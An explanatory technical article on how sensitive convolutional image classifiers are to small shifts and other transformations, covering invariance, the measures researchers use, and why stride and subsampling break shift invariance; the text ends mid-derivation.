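# Transformation sensitivity of convolutional networks: measurement, robustness and typical images

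## Convolutional networks, invariance and typical images

A convolutional neural network is a program that learns from labelled photographs how to label new ones. Its transformation sensitivity is how much its output changes when the input changes in a way that should not affect the answer. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) placed a photograph of a Kuvasz, a large white breed of dog, inside a bigger frame and moved it vertically. Pictures one pixel apart look identical to a person, but the score for "Kuvasz" in InceptionResNet-V2, a network 134 layers deep, dropped abruptly between almost identical positions. The score for a photograph of lotion collapsed in the same way when the object grew very slightly. The score for a polar bear in a BBC film also collapsed when the bear moved a little between frames,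 without any editing of the images.

The problem Azulay and Weiss found also occurs in newer networks. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, cut 32 overlapping windows out of one photograph of a golf ball and ran each through DINOv2, a much larger model that is not convolutional. The ball was fully visible in every window, but the probability of "golf ball" changed sharply between windows a few pixels apart. Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, begin by observing that people still widely assume convolutional networks are immune to shifts, although a one-pixel shift can change the answer.

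### From image to label

A colour picture 32 pixels wide and 32 high is a grid of 3,072 numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). The simplest neural networks flatten that grid into a list, so nothing in their design marks two pixels as neighbours. *Convolutional Neural Networks*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, explains that if the pixels of every picture are scrambled in the same fixed way and such a network is retrained, it reaches the same accuracy as before, although a person sees only static.

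A convolutional layer preserves the grid layout of an image. It slides a small block of weights, called a filter or kernel, across the image, multiplies the weights by the values underneath at each position, and adds up the products. Princeton's *Convolutional Nets*, a chapter of lecture notes, gives the example of a three-by-three-pixel filter with a column of 1s on the left, 0s in the middle and −1s on the right. The products cancel over a patch of flat colour, but their sum is large over a vertical edge that is bright on the left and dark on the right. The sums form a grid called a feature map, which shows where the filter's pattern occurs in the image. In a working network, the weights are learned in training rather than written by hand.

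*Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025), the slides of a Stanford course, gives the sizes for the 32-pixel colour picture. A 5-by-5 filter covers 75 numbers at a time and fits in 28 positions across and 28 down, which produces a 28-by-28 feature map. Six filters produce six feature maps. The next layer treats these as an image with six channels, and its filters respond to combinations of the patterns found by the first layer. First-layer filters often come to detect edges and colour contrasts, while deeper ones respond to larger structures such as eyes or letters. A nonlinearity is applied between the layers, usually ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Without it, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to a single larger convolution.

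Feature maps also have to shrink. Each number in a deep layer depends on a patch of the original image, and with 3-by-3 filters that patch widens by only two pixels per layer, so a photograph 224 pixels wide would need 112 layers before any single number depended on its full width. Designers therefore downsample along the way. Max pooling replaces each small window of a feature map with the largest value in it. The stride is how far the window moves between positions, so a 2-by-2 window with a stride of 2 halves the width and the height. Convolutional layers can use strides as well. For example, a filter three wide has five positions on a row of seven at stride 1, and three at stride 2. A stride of s keeps every s-th position and discards the others, which is also known as subsampling.

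At the end the network has to turn grids into a label. Many modern designs use global average pooling, which averages each of the last feature maps into one number, roughly how much of that feature the image contains, wherever it sits. Older designs such as VGG16 pass the whole final grid to fully connected layers, in which every position has its own weights. Either way the last layer produces a score for each class. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

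p_k = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

Here s_k is the score of class k, and the sum runs over all classes. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0.1 become probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability. When the two highest scores are nearly equal, a tiny change can reverse their order and change the label. A probability can also fall from 0.9 to 0.5 without changing the label. Anyone who measures sensitivity has to decide whether to count changes in the label, changes in the probability, or both.

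### Invariance and equivariance

An output is invariant to a transformation if it stays the same when the input is transformed, and equivariant if it transforms in a corresponding way. A label should be invariant to shifts, since a dog is still a dog when it moves from the left of the picture to the right. A feature map should be equivariant to shifts, so that if the dog moves three pixels, the response to its ear also moves three pixels.

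*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) gives an example small enough to work by hand, a one-dimensional "image" of eight numbers. In the table below, the shift is cyclic, so the number that leaves at the right re-enters at the left. The pooling window also wraps around.

| Step | Original | Shifted by one |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 | 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 |
| Larger of each neighbouring pair, stride 1 | 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 | 1 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 |
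| Average of the stride-1 output | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Larger of each neighbouring pair, stride 2 | 0 1 0 1 | 1 1 1 1 |
| Average of the stride-2 output | 0.5 | 1 |

At stride 1, shifting the input moves the pooled output by one place, so pooling is equivariant. Averaging then gives 0.75 in both cases, so the average is invariant. Shift-invariant classifiers are based on the idea that if every layer is equivariant, averaging at the end removes the dependence on position. At stride 2 this fails, because no shift turns 0 1 0 1 into 1 1 1 1, and the averages differ by a factor of two.

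Teaching material often omits this. The slides by Li and colleagues credit max pooling with "invariance to small spatial shifts" and present both convolution and pooling as operations that commute with translation. The first claim is partly right. As the notes from Princeton explain, a strong response anywhere inside a 2-by-2 window gives the same pooled value, so a feature can move within its window without changing that value. But a one-pixel shift moves many features into a different window, and Zhang's eight numbers are a counterexample to the claim that pooling commutes with translation.

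### The transformations, and training on them

Shifting an image leaves a gap at one edge that must be filled. A cyclic shift fills it with the pixels that fall off the opposite edge. This loses no information, so Zhang could attribute any change in the features to the network itself. A crop shift moves a window over a larger photograph, so one column of pixels drops out and a new one comes in. Shifman and Weiss regard this as the realistic case because it is what happens when a camera turns slightly.

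Shifts, rotations and rescalings are all affine transformations, which send a point at position v to Mv + b, where M is a matrix and b a fixed displacement, and which keep straight lines straight. A smooth deformation can bend straight lines because it moves each pixel by its own small amount, with neighbouring pixels moving nearly together. Noise leaves every pixel in place and adds a small random amount to its value.

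The amount a transformation changes pixel values is a poor measure of how visible it is. Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, point out that an imperceptible shift can leave an image numerically far from the original. For example, if an image of a picket fence shifts by the width of one slat, white lands on dark nearly everywhere, but the fence looks the same. A shift that nobody can see may therefore change a network's input much more than the faint noise it tolerates.

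The usual remedy is data augmentation, which means training on transformed copies of the images while keeping their labels. Most of this research uses ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, and the common form of augmentation for it is the random crop. Shifman and Weiss follow the standard procedure of resizing each photograph to 256 × 256 pixels and giving the network a 224 × 224 window of it. The window has 33 × 33 = 1,089 possible positions, and adjacent positions are one pixel apart.

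### Why people expected invariance

The expectation of invariance predates the modern networks that failed to meet it. *Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980) describes an early ancestor of these networks, designed to tolerate changes in position. It presents the design both as a hypothesis about the brain and as a "drastic solution" to a long-standing problem in character recognition. The network alternates layers of two kinds of cell, modelled on what the physiologists Hubel and Wiesel had proposed for the visual cortex. S-cells detect features. All the S-cells in one sheet share the same connections but look at different places, like a filter in a modern convolutional layer. A C-cell responds if at least one S-cell in its neighbourhood responds strongly, much like pooling. Each stage tolerates a small displacement, and this tolerance accumulates across stages.

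Fukushima simulated the network on a 16-by-16 input grid. He presented each of the digits 0 to 4 twenty times at random positions. Each digit then activated a different single cell in the last layer. He wrote that the response of this layer "is not affected by the pattern's position at all". The response also held for distorted, resized and noisy digits. In a footnote, he added that the random positions had made learning harder, and that always presenting each digit in the same place would have worked as well. In his account, the tolerance came from the network's wiring rather than from the variety of the examples.

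Five digits on a blank background are weak evidence for a general claim, and with ten digits the network worked only when he tuned it carefully. His design also used fewer cells in deeper layers, from 16 by 16 in the first layer of S-cells to a single cell per sheet in the last, and this reduction later became stride. But the field adopted the idea almost unchanged. LeCun and colleagues trained networks of this type to read handwritten ZIP codes in 1989. According to Li and colleagues, convolutional networks dominated every task in computer vision from about 2012 to 2020. Transformers, which let different patches of an image exchange information directly, have since taken over much of that work, though Dive into Deep Learning still describes convolutional networks as a cornerstone alongside them. Chaman and Dokmanić remark that for most of this history researchers simply assumed shift invariance.

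Training with random crops was a second reason to expect invariance. A network trained this way is as likely to receive an image as the same image shifted by one pixel, so it should have learned invariance even if the architecture didn't guarantee it. Azulay and Weiss still found the abrupt jumps in networks trained with augmentation, so neither the architecture nor the training data had made these networks invariant.

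### Typical and unusual images

They attribute the second failure to the images the network is trained on. Training rewards correct answers on the training photographs and their crops, not invariance on pictures in general. A network can fully meet this objective by becoming stable on images like those in the training set, and any stability on other images is a by-product.

The training set covers a rather narrow range of pictures because people do not point cameras at random. Nearly all of ImageNet's photographs of Tibetan terriers are close-ups with the dog's face in the middle. Azulay and Weiss call this regularity the photographer's bias. A new, centred close-up of a terrier is a typical image because the training data contain many others like it. A photograph that shows the same dog from across a garden, small and off to one side, with a bench and a bicycle in view, is unusual. A person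 recognises the terrier in both, but the training set contains few images like the second, and Azulay and Weiss found most of the network's sensitivity to one-pixel shifts in such unusual images.

Typicality in this sense is a relation between an image and a particular training set. The garden photograph would be typical for a network trained on footage from security cameras. Typicality is also distinct from image quality, since a sharp, well-lit picture can be unusual and a blurred one typical. Azulay and Weiss measured typicality by comparing an image with the most similar images in the training data.

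If they are right, a network is only partly invariant. Its invariance covers familiar pictures and weakens beyond them, whereas Fukushima claimed invariance for any pattern. The examples of a dog and a golf ball are not enough to support this. Studies need to measure how often such failures occur, and whether the rate differs between changed labels and changed probabilities, or between random shifts and the worst available shift. The cause is also disputed. Chaman and Dokmanić mainly blame stride, while Alabau-Bosque and colleagues mainly blame fully connected layers. Fully connected layers cannot be the full explanation, because InceptionResNet-V2 ends in global pooling and its scores still jumped. If redesigning the layers removes the sensitivity, it is also unclear what the photographer's bias contributed.

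Another question is whether networks that are less sensitive to shifts or noise also make fewer errors on new photographs. Stability under one transformation might also carry over to other transformations, or to changes chosen by an adversary. Most practically, if a network's output is less stable on unusual images, then slightly changing a single input and measuring the change in output could show how far that input lies from the training data, without searching that data.

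## How sensitivity to a transformation is measured

The measured sensitivity of a network to a transformation depends on the images, the transformation and its size, the output being measured, and how the results are combined into one number. Two papers can both report how often a small shift changes a network's prediction and still differ on all four, so their numbers are often not comparable.

Most studies draw their images at random from a validation set, which the network did not train on. The choice of images affects the measured sensitivity. Chaman and Dokmanić erased small square patches from test images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-pixel colour pictures in ten classes, before shifting them. As the patches grew, the shifts more often changed the predictions of networks that used data augmentation or blurring for stability. Shifts also changed these networks' predictions more often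 when the test images were upside down.

In *Studying Invariances of Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, Bunne, Rahmann and Wolf (2018) gradually increased nine kinds of change, including shifts, rotations, blur and noise, in two networks. The predictions stayed stable up to a threshold and then failed. The threshold depended on the class as well as the transformation. Rotation hardly affected the score for oranges, which look the same at any angle. For objects with mirror symmetry, the score fell and then recovered near 180 degrees. A single rotation threshold for a network therefore depends partly on which classes are in the test set.

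The output is usually the predicted label or its probability, but it can also be a layer's features or the photograph that a search based on those features retrieves. Studies usually take a plain average of the results over images. *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?* (2026), a study of programs that score how well a caption fits a picture, recommends pairing each image with its transformed copy and reporting the median change, along with an estimate from a statistical model that gives every image and category its own baseline.

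### Four ways to move an image by one pixel

Azulay and Weiss took 1,000 random images from the ImageNet validation set and six pretrained networks. VGG16, ResNet50 and InceptionResNetV2 came from the software package Keras, and VGG16, ResNet50 and DenseNet121 from PyTorch. They made two nearly identical versions of each image, using four protocols:

- In the crop protocol, they cut a random square out of the photograph and resized it to fit the network's input. For the second version they moved the square diagonally by one pixel.
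- In the black embedding protocol, they shrank the photograph until its shorter side measured 100 pixels and placed it at random in a black 224 × 224 frame. They then moved it by one pixel.
- The inpainted embedding protocol was the same, except that they filled the frame with weighted averages of nearby image pixels instead of black.
- In the rescaling protocol, they left the small picture where it was in the black frame and enlarged it by one pixel, for example from 100 × 100 to 101 × 101.

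They recorded two quantities. The flip rate, which they write P(top-1 change), is the share of images whose predicted class differs between the two versions. The mean absolute change follows the class that had the highest probability in the first version and averages how far its probability moves:

mean absolute change = average over images of |p_k(second version) − p_k(first version)|

Here k is the top class for the first version. A fall from 0.9 to 0.5 contributes 0.4 to this average.

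| Network | Flip rate, crop | Flip rate, black embedding | Mean absolute change, crop | Mean absolute change, black embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (PyTorch) | 6.2% | 18% | 0.038 | 0.06 |
| VGG16 (Keras) | 5% | 11% | 0.027 | 0.03 |
| ResNet50 (PyTorch) | 6.1% | 20% | 0.04 | 0.086 |
| ResNet50 (Keras) | 14% | 29% | 0.058 | 0.093 |
| DenseNet121 (PyTorch) | 6.8% | 19% | 0.045 | 0.079 |

Azulay and Weiss present the results for InceptionResNetV2, and for inpainting and rescaling, only in a chart. The highest flip rates across all conditions approach 30%. Each protocol applies the same kind of one-pixel change to every image, without searching for a harmful shift.

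With 1,000 images, the standard error is about 0.8 percentage points for a flip rate near 6% and about 1.3 points for one near 20%. The three PyTorch networks are therefore indistinguishable on crops. The two copies of ResNet50 share a design, but one copy's predictions flip more than twice as often as the other's. For VGG16, the Keras copy's predictions flip less often. These figures describe particular trained networks and should not be quoted as properties of an architecture.

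Black embedding raises the flip rate by a factor of two to three. One objection is that this test is unfair because the networks never trained on small pictures in black frames. Azulay and Weiss answer that the result still rules out full invariance, though not invariance limited to familiar images. The objection doesn't apply to the crop protocol, which copies the usual training procedure and still produces flips in 5% to 14% of images.

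### Random shifts and the worst shift

The experiment above applies one change to each image. With many possible shifts, there are two natural questions: how often a random shift changes the label, and how many images have at least one shift that does. Write f(x) for the predicted class of image x, and T_δ(x) for the image after shift δ. Then:

flip rate = probability, over random x and δ, that f(T_δ(x)) ≠ f(x)

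consistency = 1 − flip rate

worst-case robustness = share of images x with f(T_δ(x)) = f(x) for every allowed δ

Suppose an experimenter tries eight shifts on each of 100 images. The prediction never flips for 90 of the images, and it flips on two shifts for each of the other ten. That makes 20 flips in 800 trials, a flip rate of 2.5%, but 10% of the images are vulnerable and worst-case robustness is 90%. If the same 20 flips were spread over 20 different images, the flip rate would still be 2.5%, but 20% of the images would be vulnerable. In general, with n shifts per image, the vulnerable share lies between the flip rate and n times the flip rate.

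Shifman and Weiss measured the flip rate and the vulnerable share on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with crop shifts. For ResNet50, a random one-pixel shift changed the label 5.5% of the time, while 13.6% of images had at least one one-pixel shift that changed it. At a shift size of nine pixels, the flip rate rose only to 8.4%, but the vulnerable share rose to 30.2%. DINOv2 showed the same pattern at lower rates: the flip rate rose from 2.4% to 4.1% and the vulnerable share from 6.6% to 15.8%. A larger set of shifts is more likely to include one that changes the label, so a worst-case figure means little without the size of the set.

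Papers also use "consistency" for different measurements. Zhang compares two randomly shifted copies with each other, and neither has to be the original. In the example with ten vulnerable images, suppose both flips on an image lead to the same wrong class. Two random shifts of that image then disagree with probability 2 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 0.375, so the same network has a consistency of 96.25% by Zhang's definition and 97.5% when shifted copies are compared with the original. Shifman and Weiss describe consistency in one sentence as the probability that the output changes, but their equation and results use the probability that it stays the same.

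The appropriate measure depends on who controls the shift. A random measure estimates how often an ordinary user will run into the problem. *Alias-Free Convnets* (Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry, 2023) makes a case for the worst-case measure with the example of a person who wants to fool a face scanner and can keep moving until it reports a match. The paper's measure, adversarial accuracy, is stricter than worst-case robustness because it counts only images that the network labels correctly at every position. A standard ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional design, had an ordinary accuracy of 82.1%, and its prediction stayed the same under 94.8% of random whole-pixel cyclic shifts. Its adversarial accuracy over a grid of 961 positions was 76.6%.

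Flip rate and worst-case robustness are calculated without the correct label, so a network that answers "dog" to every picture has a perfect score on both. *When Does an E(2)-Steerable CNN Guarantee Invariant Galaxy Classification?* (2026) tested classifiers designed to give the same answer when a galaxy image is rotated by a quarter turn or reflected. One of them had a flip rate of 0% under those changes. When the galaxy was 12 pixels off centre, the flip rate was still 0%, but accuracy fell from 91.8% to 64.3% because the classifier gave the same wrong answer in every orientation. Another design, also with a 0% flip rate, lost almost no accuracy off centre, so the flip rate for rotations and reflections gave no information about the effect of shifts.

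### The smallest transformation that changes the label

Instead of fixing the size of a transformation and counting flips, an experimenter can look for the smallest transformation that causes one. Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Manitest*, define the invariance score of an image I as:

Δ(I) = minimum of d(e, τ) / ‖I‖ over all transformations τ with f(I_τ) ≠ f(I)

Here e is the transformation that does nothing, I_τ is the transformed image, d is a distance, and ‖I‖ is the overall magnitude of the image's pixel values. A network's score is the average over many images, and a larger score means more invariance.

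The difficult part is the distance. A transformation might combine a shift of three pixels, a rotation of five degrees and some enlargement, and there is no obvious way to add pixels to degrees. The difference in pixel values doesn't work either. Once a small object has moved completely clear of its old position, moving it further or turning it around leaves that difference unchanged, although the transformation has become much larger. Fawzi and Frossard therefore transform the image gradually and add up the small pixel differences along the way:

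L(γ) = ∫ ‖dI_γ(t)/dt‖ dt, for t from 0 to 1

where γ is a path from the original to the transformed image. The distance is the length of the shortest such path, which mathematicians call the geodesic distance.

The Manitest method lays a grid over the possible transformations, with steps of half a pixel, nine degrees and 0.1 in scale. It works outwards from the untransformed image in order of distance, runs the classifier at each grid point and stops when the label first changes. On the MNIST set of handwritten digits, a convolutional network with a test error of 0.7% scored 1.7 for shifts, while a classifier based on fixed mathematical filters scored 2.1, even though its test error was almost the same, at 0.8%.

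This exhaustive search quickly becomes slow, because the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of parameters. *Geometric robustness of deep networks* (Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2017) replaces it with a guided search called ManiFool. At each step, the algorithm calculates which change in pixel values would most reduce the difference between the current class's score and another class's score. Most such changes are not geometric, so it keeps only the part that a small shift, rotation or rescaling could produce, applies that transformation and repeats until the label changes. It does this for several alternative classes and keeps the smallest transformation it finds.

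ManiFool can miss a smaller transformation than the one it finds, and its score then overstates the network's robustness. On 1,000 digits, it gave a score of 1.68 for shifts, against 1.54 for Manitest, with almost equal running times. For combinations of shift, rotation and scaling, the scores were 1.26 and 1.25, but ManiFool took 3.1 seconds per image and Manitest 29.5. ManiFool loses little accuracy and is fast enough to use on ImageNet networks.

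Kanbak and colleagues then scored several of those networks on 5,000 photographs. Deeper networks were more invariant within each family, but not always between families, since ResNet-18 scored below the shallower VGG-16. They also measured sensitivity to random transformations by finding the distance at which half of them change the label. The two scores were correlated but ranked the networks somewhat differently. ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 did better than the VGG networks against random transformations, but this advantage appeared only partly in the smallest-transformation score.

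### Looking inside the network

To find where sensitivity arises in a network, experimenters have to examine the layers before the output label. Zhang compares two feature maps, one computed from the shifted image and the other computed from the original image and then shifted. In an equivariant layer the two maps agree. *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (2026) uses a numerical difference score for single downsampling layers. Ordinary max pooling scored 2.77 and the paper's proposed method scored 0.00. Both scores come from a single 32 × 32 image and apply to the layer, not to the labels of a full network.

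Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks*, measure individual units, the numbers that a network computes along the way. They record a unit's value for every combination of image and transformation, in a table with one row per image and one column per transformation. Transformation variance is the average variance within a row, where only the transformation changes. Sample variance is the average variance within a column, where only the image changes. Their main measure is the ratio of the two:

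normalised variance = transformation variance / sample variance

For example, a unit might have values of 2 and 4 for two positions of one image, 6 and 8 for a second image, and 10 and 12 for a third. The variance across positions is 2 for each image, and the variance across images is 16 for each position, so the normalised variance is 2/16 = 0.125. A value of 0 means exact invariance, and values below 1 mean that the unit responds less to the transformation than to a change of image.

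The division is necessary because units work on very different scales, but it causes problems when the sample variance is close to zero. For example, if every image in a dataset has a black border, a unit whose receptive field lies on the border barely varies between images, and the ratio can become enormous once a shift moves part of an object into that field. A unit that never responds gives zero divided by zero, and Quiroga and colleagues set its score to 1 by convention.

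Quiroga and colleagues designed these scores partly to replace a measure that Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2009. That measure gives each unit a threshold that it exceeds on about 1% of inputs, and compares how often the unit exceeds it on transformed images and on images in general. Quiroga and colleagues object that the choice of 1% has no justification and that units in modern networks are not simply on or off. Using their own measures, they found that the pattern of invariance inside a network hardly changed when they retrained it from different random starting weights, but did change with the dataset and the transformation.

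All of these scores treat any change in a unit as a loss of invariance, even if the layer has kept the information and stored it somewhere else. Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026), in *SEIS*, try to separate the two. SEIS stands for Subspace-based Equivariance and Invariance Scores, and the calculation goes as follows:

1. Run a batch of images and their transformed copies through the network, and collect the feature maps from one layer.
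2. Arrange each set of maps as a matrix, with a row for every position in the map and a column for every combination of image and channel.
3. Discard minor patterns and keep the directions that account for 99% of the variation.
4. Use canonical correlation analysis, a standard statistical method, to find a weighted combination of rows in one matrix that correlates as strongly as possible with a weighted combination in the other. Repeat for further pairs.

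The equivariance score is the average correlation across the pairs. It is high if a linear formula can recover the original spatial information from the transformed features. The invariance score is high only if the two sets of weights in each pair are also similar, which means the information has stayed in the same arrangement. The method does not need labels or a description of the transformation.

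Lin and colleagues first checked the scores on cases with a known answer. Both scores were close to 1 for two identical copies of a feature map. Shifting, rotating or rescaling the map itself left equivariance above 0.85 but sharply reduced invariance. Both scores were near zero for unrelated random data. The team then applied small random combinations of rotation, shift and rescaling to images from CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. In a ResNet-18, equivariance was about 0.95 in the early layers and declined with depth, while invariance rose from about 0.11 to 0.34.

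Even the deepest layer is therefore far from invariant by this measure. The labels may still be stable, because the global average at the end of a ResNet can remove differences in spatial arrangement. SEIS detects only linear relations, so information that a layer re-encodes nonlinearly would appear to be lost.

### How the margin distorts the comparison

The margin is the gap between the scores of the top class and the runner-up. It affects every measure based on the output, because the same change in the scores has very different consequences for a confident prediction and a close one. With only two classes, the softmax probability of the top class depends on the margin m alone:

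p = 1 / (1 + exp(−m))

Suppose, as an invented example, that a shift reduces the margin by 0.5 in each of two images. In the first, the margin falls from 3 to 2.5, and the probability falls from 0.953 to 0.924, a change of about 0.03. In the second, the margin falls from 0.3 to −0.2, which flips the label, and the probability falls from 0.574 to 0.450, a change of about 0.12. The network's scores are equally sensitive in both images, but a flip rate counts only the second, and the mean absolute change in probability gives the second about four times the weight of the first.

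Azulay and Weiss report both measures partly to account for near-ties. If all the flips came from near-ties in which the probabilities barely moved, the mean absolute change would be almost zero. It was between 0.027 and 0.093, which rules this out. The mean absolute change still depends on the margin between the two classes, however, because the softmax curve is steepest where they are tied.

The scale of the scores also complicates comparisons between networks. If all of a network's scores were doubled, its labels and therefore its flip rate would stay the same. In the illustration, however, the change for the confident image would shrink from 0.03 to 0.004, and the change for the close one would grow from 0.12 to 0.24. The mean absolute change thus depends on a network's general confidence as well as its response to shifts. Smallest-transformation scores have a similar problem, because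 a near-tied image needs only a small transformation to change its label.

Experimenters can reduce the confound by comparing images with similar margins or by measuring the change in the margin itself. They can also use effective invariance, which weights stability by the confidence of the prediction. The confound is especially important when comparing typical and unusual images, because unusual images may have smaller margins before the transformation. If they do, a higher flip rate would not show that the network's scores react more strongly to the transformation.

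### Borders, interpolation and the type of shift

Describing an experiment as "a shift of one pixel" leaves out how the gap at the edge was filled, and each method adds its own change to the image. A cyclic shift leaves a seam where opposite edges of the picture meet. A black frame adds a hard outline that few photographs have. A crop shift avoids both problems, but the two versions then contain slightly different information.

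Michaeli and colleagues designed a network that is provably invariant to cyclic shifts and scores 100% consistency on them. However, when Shifman and Weiss tested it with crop shifts, 2.7% of images had a one-pixel shift that changed the label. No design could guarantee invariance to crop shifts of every size, because a large enough shift removes the object from the picture. Cyclic and crop shifts coincide in a few settings. Michaeli and colleagues mention retinal scans, which have a uniform background, and panoramic cameras, whose pictures wrap around horizontally.

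Shifting an image by a fraction of a pixel requires a choice of interpolation method, because the new sample points fall between the original pixels. Bilinear interpolation takes weighted averages of neighbouring pixels, so a half-pixel shift also blurs the image slightly. Sinc interpolation reconstructs a smooth signal from all the pixels in a row and preserves fine detail, but it can introduce other artefacts. Michaeli and colleagues applied sinc-interpolated cyclic shifts to a network built with Chaman and Dokmanić's method, which is designed for whole-pixel shifts. The network's consistency was 99.998% for whole-pixel shifts and 93.2% for half-pixel shifts, only slightly above the ordinary version's 92.0%.

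These details can change which network appears more robust. Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, compared several transformers by their accuracy under the worst available shift. A plain vision transformer lost the most accuracy under crop shifts, but under fractional shifts with bilinear interpolation it did better than three designs that build in more spatial structure, a result Michaeli and Soudry call surprising. A claim that one network is "more robust to shifts" than another therefore has to specify the kind of shift.

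Blur from interpolation is the easiest of these side effects to check for. *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?* includes a suitable control, blurring the original image without moving anything. Blur alone changed the scores much less than moving the content did, so loss of detail could not explain the effect of position. Studies of fractional shifts in classifiers could use the same control.

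The table below lists the main measures. Studies of noise often use the Jacobian norm, which describes how sharply the output changes in response to tiny changes in pixel values. Some studies of geometric changes use relative stability or the Lie derivative.

| Measure | What it reports | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate, or consistency | How often a random transformation changes the label | Changes in probability that leave the label alone; whether a few images cause most of the flips; whether the label is correct |
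| Mean absolute change | How far the top class's probability moves on average | Whether the label changes; whether a difference between networks comes only from the scale of their scores |
| Worst-case robustness | The share of images that keep their label under every allowed transformation | How rare the harmful transformations are; any transformation outside the set or between grid points |
| Smallest transformation (Manitest, ManiFool) | How far an image has to move before its label changes | How many transformations of the same size are harmless; smaller ones that the search overlooked |
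| Normalised variance | How strongly a unit responds to a transformation, relative to a change of image | Information that the layer has moved rather than lost; whether later layers cancel the change |
| SEIS | Whether a layer keeps spatial information, and whether it keeps it in the same arrangement | Nonlinear re-encoding; whether the final label is stable |

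## Why subsampling makes networks sensitive to shifts

A network that never subsamples and ends in global pooling gives the same output wherever an object sits, apart from effects at the image borders. Azulay and Weiss prove this in two steps. Let r(x) be the response of one feature detector at position x. At stride 1, every layer performs the same calculation at every position, so shifting the image by δ shifts the whole map r by δ. Global pooling then adds up the map, and moving the terms of a sum around does not change the total:

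Σ_x r(x − δ) = Σ_x r(x)

Averaging only divides this total by a fixed number. Adding a ReLU doesn't invalidate the result, because a ReLU applies the same function at every position. The result holds for any weights and any image, including images unlike anything in the training set.

The proof applies to shifts by whole pixels. A shift by half a pixel produces new pixel values, and a ReLU can then create detail too fine for the pixel grid to represent. Michaeli and Soudry therefore list both downsampling and nonlinear layers as sources of the problem.

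### What stride changes

*Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs* (Mouton, Myburgh and Davel, 2021) gives an example with a filter of weights 1, 0, 1, which adds the values of a position's two neighbours.

| Input | Output at stride 1 | Sum | Output at stride 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 0 1 2 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 2 1 2 0 0 | 6 | 0 1 1 0 | 2 |
| Shifted by one | 0 0 0 1 2 1 2 0 | 6 | 0 0 2 2 | 4 |
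| Shifted by two | 0 0 0 0 1 2 1 2 | 6 | 0 0 1 1 | 2 |

At stride 2, the layer keeps either the 1s or the 2s, depending on the input's position. Shifting the input by two places produces the original output shifted by one place. In general, a layer with stride s is equivariant only to shifts by multiples of s. *Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) attributes this to the fixed sampling grid, which keeps the same positions whatever the input contains.

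In two dimensions, shifting an image can make a layer with stride s produce s² different outputs, counting outputs that are shifted copies of each other as one. The strides of successive layers multiply. Azulay and Weiss put the total subsampling factor of InceptionResNetV2 at 60, so only one shift in 60² = 3,600 is certain to leave its pooled features unchanged.

Zhang measured this loss inside a VGG network with five max-pooling layers of stride 2, trained on CIFAR-10. The shifts were cyclic and the filters wrapped around the edges, so the borders could not contribute. The feature maps were perfectly equivariant up to the first subsampling step. After it, they were exactly equivariant only for shifts by multiples of 2 pixels, and each further step doubled that number. After five steps it is 32, the full width of the image, so the network's design guarantees stability only for cyclic shifts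 that leave the image unchanged.

The same periodic pattern appears in accuracy. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues trained small digit classifiers with global average pooling and pooling windows 2, 3 or 4 pixels wide. As the digits shifted, accuracy fell and recovered, peaking at multiples of the window size. When they added global average pooling to VGG-16 and tested it on digits at 128 × 128 pixels, shifting reduced accuracy by at most about 4 percentage points, compared with up to 100 points in the original network. The remaining losses formed regular bands.

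This partly settles the dispute over the cause. Fully connected layers can account for most of a network's sensitivity to large shifts. Stride accounts for a smaller, periodic part, which remains when those layers are removed.

### The sampling theorem and shiftability

Whether stride does damage depends on how much fine detail the feature map contains. A row of numbers can be written as a sum of waves, from slow ones that barely change between neighbours to fast ones that alternate at every position. According to the sampling theorem, evenly spaced samples determine the whole signal if there are more than two of them per cycle of its fastest wave. Stride 2 keeps only every second position, so every wave in the map must take more than four positions per cycle to meet this condition.

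Subsampling causes aliasing when a signal varies too fast for the new sampling rate. If a layer keeps every second number of 0 1 0 1 0 1, the rapid alternation becomes a constant, either 0 0 0 or 1 1 1, depending on where the layer starts. Zhang compares this to film, where wheels can seem to turn backwards because the camera takes too few frames per rotation.

Engineers knew that subsampling makes a representation sensitive to shifts long before deep learning. In *Shiftable Multiscale Transforms* (1992), Simoncelli, Freeman and colleagues studied wavelet transforms, which split a signal into bands of coarser and finer detail and subsample each band. They chose an input that produced a single non-zero number in one band. When they moved the input by one sample, non-zero numbers appeared across all the bands. They concluded that "we cannot literally expect translation invariance" from convolution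 combined with subsampling, and defined a weaker property that such a system can have.

They called this property shiftability. A map is shiftable if the samples that the layer keeps are enough to calculate the response at every position in between. In Azulay and Weiss's notation:

r(x) = Σ_i B(x − x_i) r(x_i)

Here the x_i are the positions that the layer keeps, and B is an interpolation function that is the same for every image. By the sampling theorem, this is possible when the map contains no frequencies too high for the stride.

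When an image moves, the individual samples of a shiftable map change, but their total does not. To prove this, Azulay and Weiss add up both sides of the formula over all positions x and then change the order of the sums:

Σ_x r(x) = Σ_x Σ_i B(x − x_i) r(x_i)

= Σ_i r(x_i) Σ_x B(x − x_i)

= K Σ_i r(x_i)

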